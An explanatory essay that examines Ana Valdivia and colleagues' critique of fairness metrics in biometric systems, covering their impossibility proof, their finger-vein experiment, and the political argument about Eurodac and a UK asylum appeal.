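# Ana Valdivia's critique of fairness metrics in biometric systems

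## What does the paper argue, and against whom?

Biometric systems recognise people by physical features such as a fingerprint, a face, an iris or the pattern of veins in a finger. People use them to unlock phones, and states use them to check travellers, register asylum seekers and look for suspects. In the late 2010s a growing number of researchers began to measure whether these systems make more mistakes with women than with men, or with dark-skinned people than with light-skinned people. Some also tried to reduce these differences, which is known as debiasing.

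Valdivia, Corbera Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz (2022), in *There is an elephant in the room*, object to research on fairness metrics in biometric systems on technical and political grounds. On the technical side, they argue that no realistic biometric system can satisfy three well-known mathematical definitions of fairness at once, so any such system will be biased by at least one of them. On the political side, they argue that when a state uses biometrics to keep certain people out, equal error rates do not make the system just, and calling it "fair" lends the exclusion legitimacy. Their main examples are Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database of asylum seekers, and a British asylum appeal in which a Eurodac match counted against the appellant.

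The paper's technical and political claims could each be true without the other. The technical claim applies to a phone's face unlock as much as to a border gate. The authors say the political claim holds for border systems "even in the hypothetical case of lack of bias".

The paper also reports an experiment that tested four finger-vein recognition programs on images from 60 people, with no faces or fingerprints. In the preprint, Valdivia, Corbera-Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz (2021) acknowledge that finger-vein systems were not in use for migration control. The experiment therefore bears on the technical claim but does not measure anything about Eurodac.

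### Authors and versions

Valdivia trained in the technical side of the field she criticises. King's College London's *Dr Ana Valdivia*, a staff profile, lists a degree in mathematics, a doctorate in machine learning and language processing, and a 2021 paper on how far accuracy and fairness are compatible. At King's she worked in the Department of War Studies on SECURITY FLOWS, a project on data and border security that Claudia Aradau led with European Research Council funding. Corbera Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz held undergraduate research fellowships at the same university. This background helps explain why the paper combines a proof, an experiment and a tribunal decision. Aradau's project also supplied the archive of British asylum decisions.

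The preprint appeared in December 2021. The journal *AI and Ethics* received the paper in September 2022 and published it online on 22 December that year. By then Valdivia had moved to the Oxford Internet Institute, where her research has since turned to the supply chains and environmental impact of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ana Valdivia*.

The journal version is more cautious in places. A sentence in the preprint that biometric systems "will always be biased" became "will generally be biased", although "always" remains in the published abstract and conclusion. In the preprint's introduction, the authors fault biometrics researchers for not engaging with the latest work on fairness, while in the journal version they first fault the researchers for not engaging with the politics and social setting of the systems.

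### How biometric verification works

The paper's mathematics deals with verification, the comparison of two samples to decide whether they come from the same person. A Eurodac search is a different task, identification, in which a system searches a database for anyone who resembles the person in question.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the steps in face recognition. Software finds the face in an image. A neural network then converts it into a feature vector, a list of numbers that carries information about identity. The network has usually learned which features distinguish individuals from photographs of other people. The software compares two vectors to produce a similarity score, and the system declares a match if the score passes a decision threshold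 that the operator has set. Fingerprint and finger-vein systems extract different features but also compare a score with a threshold.

A biometric system can wrongly match samples from two different people (a false match) or fail to match two samples from the same person (a false non-match). Testers measure these errors by running many genuine comparisons (same person) and many impostor comparisons (different people) and counting the mistakes in each set. Valdivia and colleagues use "false genuine rate" for what is usually called the false match rate, and "false impostor rate" for the false non-match rate. They also object to the word "impostor" because it implies deceit, when the test only compares two people's samples.

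To see what the threshold does, suppose five genuine comparisons score 0.55, 0.68, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.91, and five impostor comparisons score 0.12, 0.25, 0.38, 0.52 and 0.62.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Raising the threshold keeps out impostors but starts to reject genuine users. No setting removes both errors here, because the two sets of scores overlap. The middle row shows the equal error rate, the value at which the two error rates match, which is a common summary of a system's accuracy. Operators rarely choose that threshold. A bank worried about fraud will want a high threshold, while someone unlocking a phone may accept a lower one.

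Which error matters more depends on how the system is used. Grother and colleagues point out that at a security gate, a false non-match usually means the traveller has to try again, while a false match lets the wrong person through. When officials search a database for people to deport, a false match can put a lawful visitor under suspicion.

The threshold also determines whether a difference in scores between groups leads to a difference in treatment. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone. If older people's genuine comparisons tend to score lower than younger people's, that threshold may reject more of them. A difference in scores that doesn't move anyone across the threshold has no effect.

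### Three definitions of fairness

The ten comparisons above can also illustrate the paper's three fairness metrics. With the threshold at 0.60, the system declares a match in four of the five genuine comparisons and one of the five impostor comparisons.

Equalised odds requires a system to accept the same share of genuine users in every demographic group (the true match rate, here 80%) and the same share of impostors in every group (the false match rate, here 20%).

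Statistical parity requires the system to declare a match in the same share of each group's comparisons, in this case 50%, regardless of who is genuine.

Predictive parity requires the share of declared matches that are correct to be the same in each group. In the example, four of the five declared matches are correct, so the share is 80%. This definition is the closest to the position of a judge or border guard who has a match and must decide how far to trust it. The paper's verbal definition is garbled and describes something nearer the true match rate, but its formula has the meaning given here.

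In practice, each definition allows a small gap between groups. Unlike the first definition, the second and third also depend on the base rate, the share of a group's comparisons that are genuine. The paper's impossibility proof depends on base rates differing between groups.

### Gender Shades and the research that followed

Valdivia and colleagues date the surge of interest in biometric fairness to one study. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They suspected that existing test sets hid failures because they contained so few dark-skinned women (4.4% of the people in one government benchmark). So they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type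 on a six-point scale, which the researchers then divided into lighter and darker halves. They ran the test in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall error rates between 6.3% and 12.1% had hidden all this. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have hidden part of it, because Face++ did better on darker men than on any other group but failed on more than a third of darker women. Social scientists call this attention to combined categories intersectional analysis, and it became the study's main methodological legacy.

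Gender Shades did not test biometric verification, though. Classifying a person's sex from one image works differently from comparing two images. Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited such studies against face recognition, which the studies had not evaluated. They then tested face recognition itself, using 189 mostly commercial algorithms and 18.27 million images, and also found differences between groups. False match rates often varied by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by less than a factor of 3. Which groups had higher rates could depend on where the software came from. Many algorithms produced high false match rates for East Asian faces, but several from China produced low ones.

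Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues surveyed this work in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020). They found that most studies dealt with faces, that researchers examined sex most often and age least, and that recognition systems tended to perform worse for women and for the very young. They also noted that many studies reported overall accuracy without separating false matches from false non-matches. Valdivia and colleagues treat the survey as representative of the field they are criticising, and use the phrase "an emerging challenge" from its subtitle as a section heading, adding a question mark.

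### The three charges

Valdivia and colleagues first argue that biometrics researchers measure bias with their own methods and ignore the more than 20 fairness definitions that machine-learning researchers had already developed. Their main example is a finger-vein study by Drozdowski and others, which compared the average and spread of similarity scores between groups and reported no statistically significant bias. Valdivia and colleagues reply that the study should have compared error rates. The way the threshold works supports them on this point, because two groups can have similar average scores and still differ at the extremes, where errors happen.

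The charge is too broad as a description of the whole field. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, had already proposed a measure for comparing the fairness of verification systems and tried it on three public face datasets. The journal version names their work as an exception and limits the charge to "part of the literature", whereas the preprint applied it to the current literature in general. In their survey, Drozdowski and colleagues make much the same complaint from inside the field, writing that most of the publications they reviewed do not treat fairness rigorously. They add that some common definitions of fairness are provably incompatible, so one can always show that a system is biased by some definition. The survey thus outlined the core of the technical claim two years before the journal article, though without a proof specific to biometrics.

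The second charge is that researchers look at sex, race or age one at a time and seldom at combinations, such as older women. In the preprint, the authors say that none of the studies they analysed examined combinations, but in the journal version they say that "most" did not. The weaker claim is safer because the survey by Drozdowski and colleagues describes a face-verification study that found the best performance for white men and the worst for Asian women. But the survey also lists intersectional analysis as work the field still had to do, so there is little dispute that the gap existed.

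The third charge matters most to Valdivia and colleagues. They say researchers ask how well a system works for each group but not what it is for. Their introductory example is gender classification. A developer can use Gender Shades as a list of faults to fix, but the program will still sort everyone into male or female and misclassify transgender people. Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves called the binary labels reductionist. Valdivia and colleagues also ask whether anyone should want an accurate version of such a program. They then ask the same about systems that help states turn migrants back.

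Here too, Drozdowski and colleagues show more awareness than the charge suggests. In their survey's section on social impact, they say that the importance of bias depends on a system's purpose, since a biased phone lock is a nuisance while bias in state surveillance could lead to unjustified arrests. They warn of mass surveillance and call for human impact assessments. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems*, also reported on a series of events that the European Association for Biometrics had organised on fairness, its measurement and standards for it. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim in Valdivia's abstract that the field "remains unperturbed" by public debate.

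The part of the third charge that remains is narrower and matters more to the political argument. The personal harms that Drozdowski and colleagues describe come mostly from mistakes, such as a false match that leads police to arrest an innocent person. They therefore suggest that differences between groups may stop mattering as absolute error rates become vanishingly small. Valdivia and colleagues accept that the systems are becoming more accurate and less biased, but this does not reassure them. If Eurodac correctly matches an asylum seeker to fingerprints taken in another country, the authorities may send that person back because of the match.

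## Do the proof and the experiment show that every biometric system is biased?

Valdivia and colleagues support their technical claim with a short proof and a test of four finger-vein programs. The proof is sound in its exact form, but it relies on a fairness metric that makes little sense for verification. The experiment is too small, and its results too inconsistent, to show much, though it gives some sign of worse results for older people.

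### The proof

The formulas need three quantities for each group: the true match rate (TMR), the false match rate (FMR) and the base rate (p). From these a tester can work out S, the share of comparisons in which the system declares a match, and V, the share of those matches that are correct:

S = TMR × p + FMR × (1 − p)

V = (TMR × p) / S

The first formula adds the genuine comparisons that the system accepts to the impostor comparisons that it accepts. The second is a case of Bayes' theorem and divides the correct matches by all the matches. If ε is a small tolerance that the tester chooses, the three metrics for groups 1 and 2 are:

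- Equalised odds: |TMR₁ − TMR₂| < ε and |FMR₁ − FMR₂| < ε
- Statistical parity: |S₁ − S₂| < ε
- Predictive parity: |V₁ − V₂| < ε

The paper's Proposition 3.3.1 concerns a non-trivial system and two groups with different base rates. If the system satisfies equalised odds and statistical parity, it cannot also satisfy predictive parity. To see why, ignore the tolerance and suppose that both groups have the same TMR and the same S. Then:

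V₁ − V₂ = TMR × (p₁ − p₂) / S

This difference is zero only if the system never accepts a genuine user or if the base rates are equal. The proposition excludes both cases, so predictive parity fails. The published proof keeps the tolerance ε and contains a small error. It assumes that if the product of two numbers is below ε, at least one of the numbers must be too. With ε = 0.05, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 is a counterexample. The exact version does not need that step.

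The argument adapts earlier work on criminal justice. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Chouldechova showed that such a gap was unavoidable, because the program roughly satisfied predictive parity while the recorded reoffending rates differed (51% and 39%). In the notation above, Chouldechova's formula is:

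FMR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × TMR

If V is the same in both groups but p differs, FMR and TMR cannot both be equal across the groups. Chouldechova notes that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan made the same observation independently. Valdivia and colleagues cite the 2017 version of Chouldechova's paper and claim only to be the first to prove such a result for biometrics.

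### Two of the metrics already conflict

Chouldechova's result sets equalised odds against predictive parity. Proposition 3.3.1 starts instead from a system that satisfies equalised odds and statistical parity, and these two are hard to combine in the first place. If both groups have the same TMR and FMR, then:

S₁ − S₂ = (TMR − FMR) × (p₁ − p₂)

When base rates differ, this can be zero only if TMR equals FMR. Such a system accepts impostors at the same rate as genuine users, so its decisions don't help tell them apart. A useful system therefore cannot exactly meet the proposition's starting conditions, whether or not predictive parity holds.

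An example shows how differently the three metrics behave:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True match rate | 97% | 97% |
| False match rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of comparisons declared a match | 48.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of declared matches that are correct | 99.9% | 99.8% |

This system satisfies equalised odds exactly and predictive parity almost exactly, but it misses statistical parity by 19 percentage points. Removing the remaining errors would not close this gap, because an error-free system would declare matches only for genuine comparisons, which make up 50% of the first group's comparisons and 30% of the second's.

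Valdivia and colleagues nevertheless list a perfect system among the exceptions in which all three metrics can hold, along with equal base rates and a trivial system that gives everyone the same answer. Only equal base rates are a valid exception. If a trivial system accepts everyone, the share of its matches that are correct equals the base rate, so predictive parity fails when base rates differ. If it rejects everyone, there are no matches to assess.

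It is hard to see why anyone would want statistical parity here. To reach it, an error-free system could let in 20 of the 70 impostors in the second group, raising that group's matches to 50 per 100 comparisons, or lock out 20 of the 50 genuine users in the first group. Because each comparison in verification has a right answer, the metric makes more sense for decisions like hiring, where an employer may want to select equal shares of each group whatever past records show. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel point out that a program can also reach statistical parity by trading one kind of error for the other within a group.

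Still, biometrics researchers do use the metric that Valdivia and colleagues chose. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2023) cites it as its general definition of a fair system, before proposing measures that compare scores.

Without statistical parity, only Chouldechova's conflict remains, and its size depends on how many mistakes a system makes. The COMPAS figures imply that only about six in ten high-risk ratings were correct, and the false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. In the example above, fewer than three matches in a thousand are wrong, and predictive parity fails by about a tenth of a percentage point. Results for fingerprints fit this pattern. *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (Godbole, Grosz and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of two leading programs on databases of 15,468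 and 1,014 people, in which differences between groups shrank as accuracy rose.

Low error rates are less reassuring when genuine comparisons are rare. If the TMR and FMR stay the same, but one comparison in 1,000 is genuine in one group and two in 1,000 in the other, a declared match is correct 49% of the time in the first group and 66% in the second, while the shares of declared matches are almost the same (0.20% and 0.29%). Genuine comparisons are similarly rare in a search through a large database, because the system compares one person's sample with those of many other people. Valdivia and colleagues do not extend their proof to such searches.

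### Where the base rate comes from

In a laboratory test, the base rate depends on which comparisons the testers decide to run. Suppose they have five images of each of six fingers from 24 women and 36 men, and compare every image with every other image from the same sex. Genuine comparisons make up 0.56% of the women's comparisons and 0.37% of the men's. The women's base rate is higher only because there are fewer women. If the testers pick comparisons so that both groups have the same base rate, equalised odds guarantees the other two metrics.

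Researchers choose which impostor comparisons to count. Kotwal and Marcel count only those within a demographic group, partly because false matches are much rarer between people from different groups. Valdivia and colleagues do not explain which impostor comparisons they ran. They argue that base rates must differ because most of their images come from European men, but a group's share of the dataset is not the same as the share of its comparisons that are genuine.

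When a biometric system is in use, base rates may differ between groups for reasons that testers don't control. If fraudsters mostly target the accounts of older bank customers, a larger share of login attempts on those accounts will come from impostors. The impossibility result then constrains the bank's system, but how much depends on how often the system is wrong.

### The original finger-vein study

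The finger-vein study that Valdivia and colleagues challenge covered more methods and more people than their own. In *Demographic Bias* (2020), Drozdowski, Prommegger and colleagues ran five recognition methods on four public datasets of 60 to 110 people each. Two methods trace the pattern of the veins (maximum curvature and principal curvature), one compares distinctive points in the image (SIFT), one compares texture (LBP), and one is a small neural network. The researchers compared scores by sex, age, finger and hand, but not by race. They found no statistically significant differences and took this to suggest a lack of bias, but called for larger datasets to confirm it.

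Their statistical test was a poor basis for that conclusion. They divided the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of the individual scores. This measures the size of the gap, but a significance test must also account for the number of scores in each average. Some of the gaps were large. With SIFT on a dataset from the University of Twente, men's genuine comparisons averaged 0.346 and women's 0.221, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. On the Salzburg dataset that Valdivia and colleagues later used, SIFT gave men and women almost identical averages.

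Valdivia and colleagues do not raise this problem. Their complaint about missing error rates is only partly right. Drozdowski and colleagues write that they checked verification performance and found no significant differences there either, but they do not report error rates for separate groups. They did put their comparison scores online, so others could have calculated those rates.

### Repeating the test

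Valdivia and colleagues couldn't access three of the four datasets because the links were broken. They ran MC, PC, SIFT and LBP on the remaining one, PLUSVein-FV3, and left out the neural network. They describe the dataset as 1,440 images of 60 people, of whom 60% were men and 90% were European.

It is unclear why Valdivia and colleagues report 1,440 images. In *OpenVein*, Kauba and colleagues, who made the dataset, report 3,600 images of 60 people in the first version and 7,200 in a later one. Idiap's *Finger-Vein database from the University of Twente* describes a different dataset with 1,440 images of 60 people, but 73% of those people were men, which doesn't match the demographic figures Valdivia and colleagues give. Valdivia and colleagues may have used a subset or copied the wrong number.

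The error rates are also several times higher than in the original study. Valdivia and colleagues report equal error rates of about 2% for MC, PC and SIFT and 16% for LBP. On a larger version of PLUSVein-FV3, with 78 people, Drozdowski and colleagues had reported 0.5%, 0.2%, 0.8% and 3.6% respectively. Some of the gaps between groups may therefore come from how Valdivia and colleagues set up the programs.

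Valdivia and colleagues applied the same threshold to every group in their fairness tests, following de Freitas Pereira and Marcel. The "serious flaw" that de Freitas Pereira and Marcel identify is the use of separate thresholds for each group, though Valdivia and colleagues' summary can give the impression that it is the use of a shared one. Researchers often draw a separate curve for each group, showing how the two error rates trade off. Two groups can have the same curve but need different thresholds to reach the same point on it. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel constructed an artificial system with three groups whose curves overlapped. At one shared threshold, it rejected 0.1% of genuine comparisons in one group, 0.9% in another and 7.1% in the third. They also argue against giving each group its own threshold in practice, because the operator would have to classify people by group and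 then treat them differently.

Valdivia and colleagues tested two thresholds. The first gave an overall false match rate of 0.1%. The second was close to the point at which a system rejects no genuine comparisons. They called a system unfair if the gap between groups exceeded 5%. Valdivia and colleagues report these gaps between men and women:

| Threshold | Method | True match rate | False match rate | Statistical parity | Predictive parity |
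|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | LBP | 29.02% | 11.36% | 47.91% | 4.98% |
| First | MC | 4.80% | 129.57% | 16.05% | 1.27% |
| First | PC | 3.58% | 421.18% | 19.12% | 2.59% |
| First | SIFT | 5.32% | 43.35% | 12.68% | 1.11% |
| Second | LBP | 0.36% | 0.42% | 0.51% | 19.19% |
| Second | MC | 0.42% | 1.92% | 1.84% | 18.67% |
| Second | PC | 1.97% | 9.33% | 8.88% | 12.71% |
| Second | SIFT | 0.36% | 0.42% | 0.61% | 19.19% |

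### How much the gaps mean

The gaps must be relative, because two rates between 0% and 100% cannot differ by 421 percentage points. A gap of 421% means one group's false match rate was about five times the other's. With an overall rate near 0.1%, the rates could be roughly 0.04% for men and 0.2% for women.

Whether this is a large difference depends on how many people use the system. It would mean about four false matches for men and 20 for women in 10,000 impostor comparisons for each sex, or about 4,000 and 20,000 in ten million. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel use absolute gaps instead. Their fairness score starts at 1 and subtracts a weighted average of the largest gaps in the two error rates. With equal weights, PC would score about 0.98 when comparing men with women, between their artificial examples of a fair system (0.999) and an unfair one (0.963). They set no cut-off for fairness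 because they see no legal or technical basis for one. Valdivia and colleagues do not justify their 5% cut-off.

The groups are also too small to measure low error rates reliably. With six fingers each, the 24 women provide about 10,300 pairs of different fingers. Comparing each pair once at a false match rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false matches on average. The six non-Europeans provide only 630 pairs, which would produce fewer than one. Valdivia and colleagues give no margins of error.

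The results at the second threshold add little evidence. A few genuine comparisons scored so low that avoiding any false non-match meant accepting nearly every comparison, and the false match rate reached 98% to 100%. (The paper's definition of this measure swaps the two errors, but the other figures fit only this reading.) Nobody would use a system with that error rate. When a system accepts every comparison, the share of matches that are correct equals the base rate, so the predictive parity gaps mostly reflect the mix of comparisons in the test. This explains why LBP and SIFT, which work in different ways, have identical predictive parity gaps for gender (19.19%) and race (3.66%).

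Some results count as fair under the authors' 5% rule. At the first threshold, MC satisfies equalised odds for race, with gaps of 3.60% and 0.07%. At the second, LBP and SIFT satisfy all three metrics for race. These results contradict the authors' statement that all the systems were consistently unfair. They do not refute the proposition, since base rates were probably close in those cases.

The text and tables disagree in other places. One sentence says that predictive parity holds at the second threshold and the other two metrics fail, but the table mostly shows the reverse. Another gives the gender gap as 421.18% for MC and 198.8% for PC. In the tables, the gender gap is 129.57% for MC and 421.18% for PC, and 198.8% is PC's gap for race.

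The results for age are more persuasive. At the first threshold, the true match rates of people over 45 and younger people differed by 6% to 9% with MC, PC and SIFT, and Valdivia and colleagues report that the older group did worse. Older men fared worst. With PC, at least a quarter of their genuine comparisons fell below the threshold, compared with 5% for the whole sample. Low genuine scores lead to false non-matches, though the authors take them as a sign of more false matches.

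Even this pattern may not hold in other datasets. In the original study, people over 45 in PLUSVein-FV3 had lower average genuine scores than younger people with LBP, PC and SIFT. In MMCBNU, another of the four datasets, the over-45s had higher averages with all four methods.

Valdivia and colleagues suggest that the older group did worse because the dataset contained few older people, and write that any system trained on it will favour young European men. That explanation works for a neural network, because it learns from examples. But Drozdowski and colleagues describe training for only one method, a neural network that Valdivia and colleagues left out. The other methods follow rules that engineers wrote for finding veins, points or textures.

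The scanner is another possible cause. Kauba and colleagues write that its finger grooves suit the average European and most Asian adults, but might need changes for younger Asian people with small hands. Valdivia and colleagues also say that finger size probably affects performance.

### The dataset's racial labels

The PLUSVein-FV3 dataset groups people into five ethnic categories: European, East Asian, Central Asian, African and "Mulatto". Valdivia and colleagues call the last label archaic and offensive. They point out that it has no link to a place and that, under Spanish colonial rule, it marked the slave status of children born to Spanish men and enslaved African women. They see it as a trace of the colonial history of biometrics. The dataset also has a direct connection to borders, which they do not mention. Kauba and colleagues acknowledge funding from PROTECT, a European Union project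 on border biometrics.

Valdivia and her coauthors argue that researchers who treat race as a personal attribute lose sight of the institutions that create racial categories and act on them. For this reason they replace the dataset's term "ethnicity" with "race". But to measure a racial gap, they also had to sort people into racial categories, and they compared 54 Europeans with everyone else. The second group had only six people: three East Asians and one person from each of the other three categories. A tester can learn almost nothing from its average about how the system treats any of these categories.

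## Why would equal error rates not make a border system just?

Valdivia and colleagues would object to Eurodac even if it never made a mistake. They give their reasons in different parts of the paper. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A fairness metric compares a system's errors, or its matches, across groups of the people it processes.
2. The metric takes no account of why those people have to give their fingerprints, or of what officials do after a correct match.
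3. Borders treat people differently by design. An EU citizen may move to another member state, while an asylum seeker must generally stay in the one responsible for the claim.
4. Equal error rates therefore leave this difference in treatment as it was.
5. If people call the system "fair", the label may help to justify the treatment.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Eurodac does not register EU citizens, so comparing the groups in it cannot show how differently the EU treats citizens and asylum seekers.

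Removing a bias can make things worse for the people it affected. When Eurodac fails to match an asylum seeker's fingerprints, that person may avoid transfer to another country. Suppose the system often misses matches for manual labourers because their fingertips are worn. If engineers reduce the labourers' false non-match rate to the same level as everyone else's, more labourers will face transfer.

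Whether the word "fair" helps governments justify such systems is an empirical question, and the rest of the argument does not depend on the answer. But the argument does need a premise missing from the list, that the difference in treatment is wrong. Every border discriminates in the sense of distinguishing between people, as a tax office distinguishes between high and low incomes, but "discriminate" can also mean to distinguish unjustly.

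In the preprint, Valdivia and colleagues write that biometrics at the border cannot be fair "given that borders' intentional function is to discriminate". In the journal version's abstract and introduction, they say only that biometrics cannot be fair if the setting is intended to discriminate. Few people would reject this conditional claim, but it leaves open whether borders are intended to discriminate. However, in the journal version's section on the finger-vein dataset, they still describe borders as mechanisms "the intention of which is to discriminate".

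### Eurodac and the Dublin rules

The Dublin rules, which European governments first signed in 1990, make one member state responsible for each asylum claim. Close family ties and earlier visas take priority, but for many people who arrive without papers, the responsible state is the first one they entered.

Eurodac helps officials find that state. It covers asylum seekers and people caught crossing an external border irregularly, according to the European Policy Centre (2025). Until 2026 it held data only on people aged 14 or over, and officials had 72 hours to submit an asylum applicant's fingerprints, according to a summary from Université Côte d'Azur.

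Most matches do not lead to a transfer, although Valdivia and colleagues write that after a match the authorities will push the asylum seeker back to the responsible state. Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe* reports that in 2025 Eurodac revealed more than 210,000 cases in which an asylum seeker was already on record in another EU country. Member states made 111,708 transfer requests that year and carried out 16,620 transfers, about 15%. If a transfer did not happen within six months, responsibility could pass to the country where the person was living, so the countries of first arrival had little reason to cooperate. "Pushback" also usually means an expulsion without any procedure, whereas a person can challenge a Dublin transfer in court.

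These figures show that the system often fails to move people, but they do not contradict the claim that its purpose is to restrict where asylum seekers can live.

### The colonial history of fingerprinting

Valdivia and colleagues connect this purpose to the origins of fingerprinting. They draw on the anthropologist Mark Maguire, who describes how a British official in India used fingerprints to prevent fraud by colonial subjects. In Britain, Francis Galton studied prisoners' fingerprints for inherited signs of race, but he reported in *Finger Prints* (1892) that he had found no pattern peculiar to any of the races he compared. Maguire argues that the promise of early biometrics went beyond catching criminals, because a state that could verify anyone's identity could control a whole population.

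The phrase "critical biometric consciousness" comes from the sociologist Simone Browne, whose book *Dark Matters* (2015) traces modern surveillance back to the control of enslaved Black people. Browne treats the branding of slaves as a forerunner of biometrics, since both use the body to identify someone, whatever that person says. She uses the phrase to call for people to recognise such connections, and links it to informed public debate, accountability for states and companies, and a right to one's own body data.

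A technology's origins cannot show that every present use of it is unjust, or the same objection would apply to unlocking a phone with a fingerprint. The history is more useful as a reason for suspicion, because officials used biometrics to manage people who had little say in the matter long before anyone worried about biased algorithms. Whether Eurodac continues the pattern depends on what officials do with it now.

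### The asylum appeal

Valdivia and colleagues' main evidence on that point is appeal PA/00240/2019, decided by the Upper Tribunal (2019), which hears British asylum appeals on points of law. The appellant was a young Kurdish man from Sulaymaniyah in Iraq. He said that his family and tribe were in a feud with another tribe, and that one relative had died in it. Unknown people had shot at a car he was in, injuring his cousin, and at the house where he lived. Valdivia and colleagues say that the house was set on fire, apparently a misreading of "fired upon".

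The Home Office refused his claim in November 2018. It did not believe there was a feud because he knew so little about it. It also pointed to inconsistencies. For example, he said he feared his father, but he had said in an earlier interview that he got on well with his family.

The Eurodac record came up when he appealed. It showed that on 22 March 2016, when he would have been about 15, officials in Dresden had fingerprinted a person with his identity. He had said in an interview, and again in court, that he left Iraq in December 2017. He denied being the person in the record.

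The first judge, Boylan-Kemp, looked at the photograph on the Eurodac document and found that it clearly showed the man in front of her. She called the evidence "unequivocal" and held that it made his "entire account unreliable". The preprint's abstract wrongly attributes "unequivocal" to the Upper Tribunal. Eurodac did not yet store facial images, so the photograph presumably came from German files, though the decision does not explain this. EU rules required a fingerprint expert to check each match, but the decision does not mention a check.

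Boylan-Kemp had other reasons for dismissing the appeal. She found it implausible that the appellant would leave his country over a feud he knew so little about, and noted that he described no specific threat to himself. She also did not believe that his family had threatened him for leaving.

Another judge, Keane, gave him permission to appeal again. Keane thought Boylan-Kemp had arguably failed to explain why a stay in Germany damaged the man's credibility. If she was thinking of his apparent failure to claim asylum there, she should have said so. Keane also suggested she had relied on her own idea of how a reasonable person would behave.

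At the Upper Tribunal, Deputy Judge O'Ryan pointed out a similar problem to the Home Office's representative. The man had given no date later than March 2016 for anything that happened to him in Iraq. He could have been shot at early in 2016, left soon afterwards and still reached Dresden by 22 March. The representative appeared to accept that the false departure date did not settle whether the rest of his account was true.

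O'Ryan nevertheless upheld the refusal. He called the Eurodac evidence "incontrovertible" and considered the lie about the date very significant. He wrote that it was "moot" whether Boylan-Kemp could treat the lie as making the whole account unreliable. He did not need to decide that question, because she had given other reasons and he found no legal error in them.

Valdivia and colleagues describe the Eurodac discrepancy as decisive and, in their introduction, say that the deputy judge dismissed any other evidence the man provided. This description fits Boylan-Kemp's remark about the entire account better than the final decision. The Home Office had refused the claim before it produced the record, and O'Ryan relied partly on findings unrelated to Eurodac.

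The case still illustrates their main point reasonably well, because the match was probably correct. The man's lawyer told the Upper Tribunal that he had accepted travelling through Germany. The alleged harm came from the first judge's inferences. She concluded from his presence in Dresden that he had given a false departure date, and therefore that everything he had said was unreliable. A system with equal error rates for every group would have produced the same record, and she could have drawn the same inferences from it.

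She could also have drawn it from a German police report or a train ticket in his name. To that extent, the problem lies in how judges assess credibility and has little to do with biometrics. But Eurodac gives governments dated records of a great many asylum seekers, and a fingerprint match is harder to dispute than a ticket. An applicant has no comparable records to support an account of a shooting in Iraq.

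The Dublin rules may also encourage the kind of false statement that Eurodac exposes. People who admit passing through Germany risk a transfer there, so they have a reason to hide it. The decision does not say why this man gave the later date. Britain still had access to Eurodac at the time. In these proceedings, the Home Office used a record from this system for allocating asylum claims as evidence that he was lying, not to send him to Germany.

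### Is there a right to cross a border?

Valdivia and colleagues say that the Dublin rules infringe "a fundamental right: the freedom of movement", which they say the United Nations recognises. Human rights treaties protect a narrower right. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets people who are lawfully in a country move around within it, and lets everyone leave any country. It gives people a right to enter only their own country. Valdivia and colleagues also quote a definition of freedom of movement from the legal scholars Elspeth Guild and Kees Groenendijk that includes rights to work, bring family and receive equal treatment with nationals. These are close to the rights EU law gives EU citizens who move between member states, and asylum seekers have no general claim to them.

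Border law might itself be unjust, though philosophers disagree about that. Joseph Carens argued in "Aliens and Citizens" (1987) that citizenship of a rich country resembles feudal privilege, since people inherit it and it greatly improves their prospects. In *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013), he added that the reasons for valuing free movement within a country, such as being able to take a job, join a partner or practise a religion, also apply across borders.

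David Miller replies in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016) that people have a right to an adequate range of such options, not to every option in the world, and that many can find an adequate range at home. Citizens also have an interest in deciding how their society develops, and immigration affects its size and culture. Miller therefore thinks states may control their borders. Carens objects that a right to an adequate range of options would not explain the right to move within a large country, where a single province might offer enough.

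If Carens is right, even an accurate and unbiased Eurodac helps to enforce an injustice. On Miller's view, treating citizens and foreigners differently is not enough reason to condemn Eurodac, but he accepts that states have duties to refugees and rejects selection by race. Valdivia and colleagues call Europe's borders "racialised", but they cite other scholars for this and do not compare how the Dublin rules treat different racial groups.

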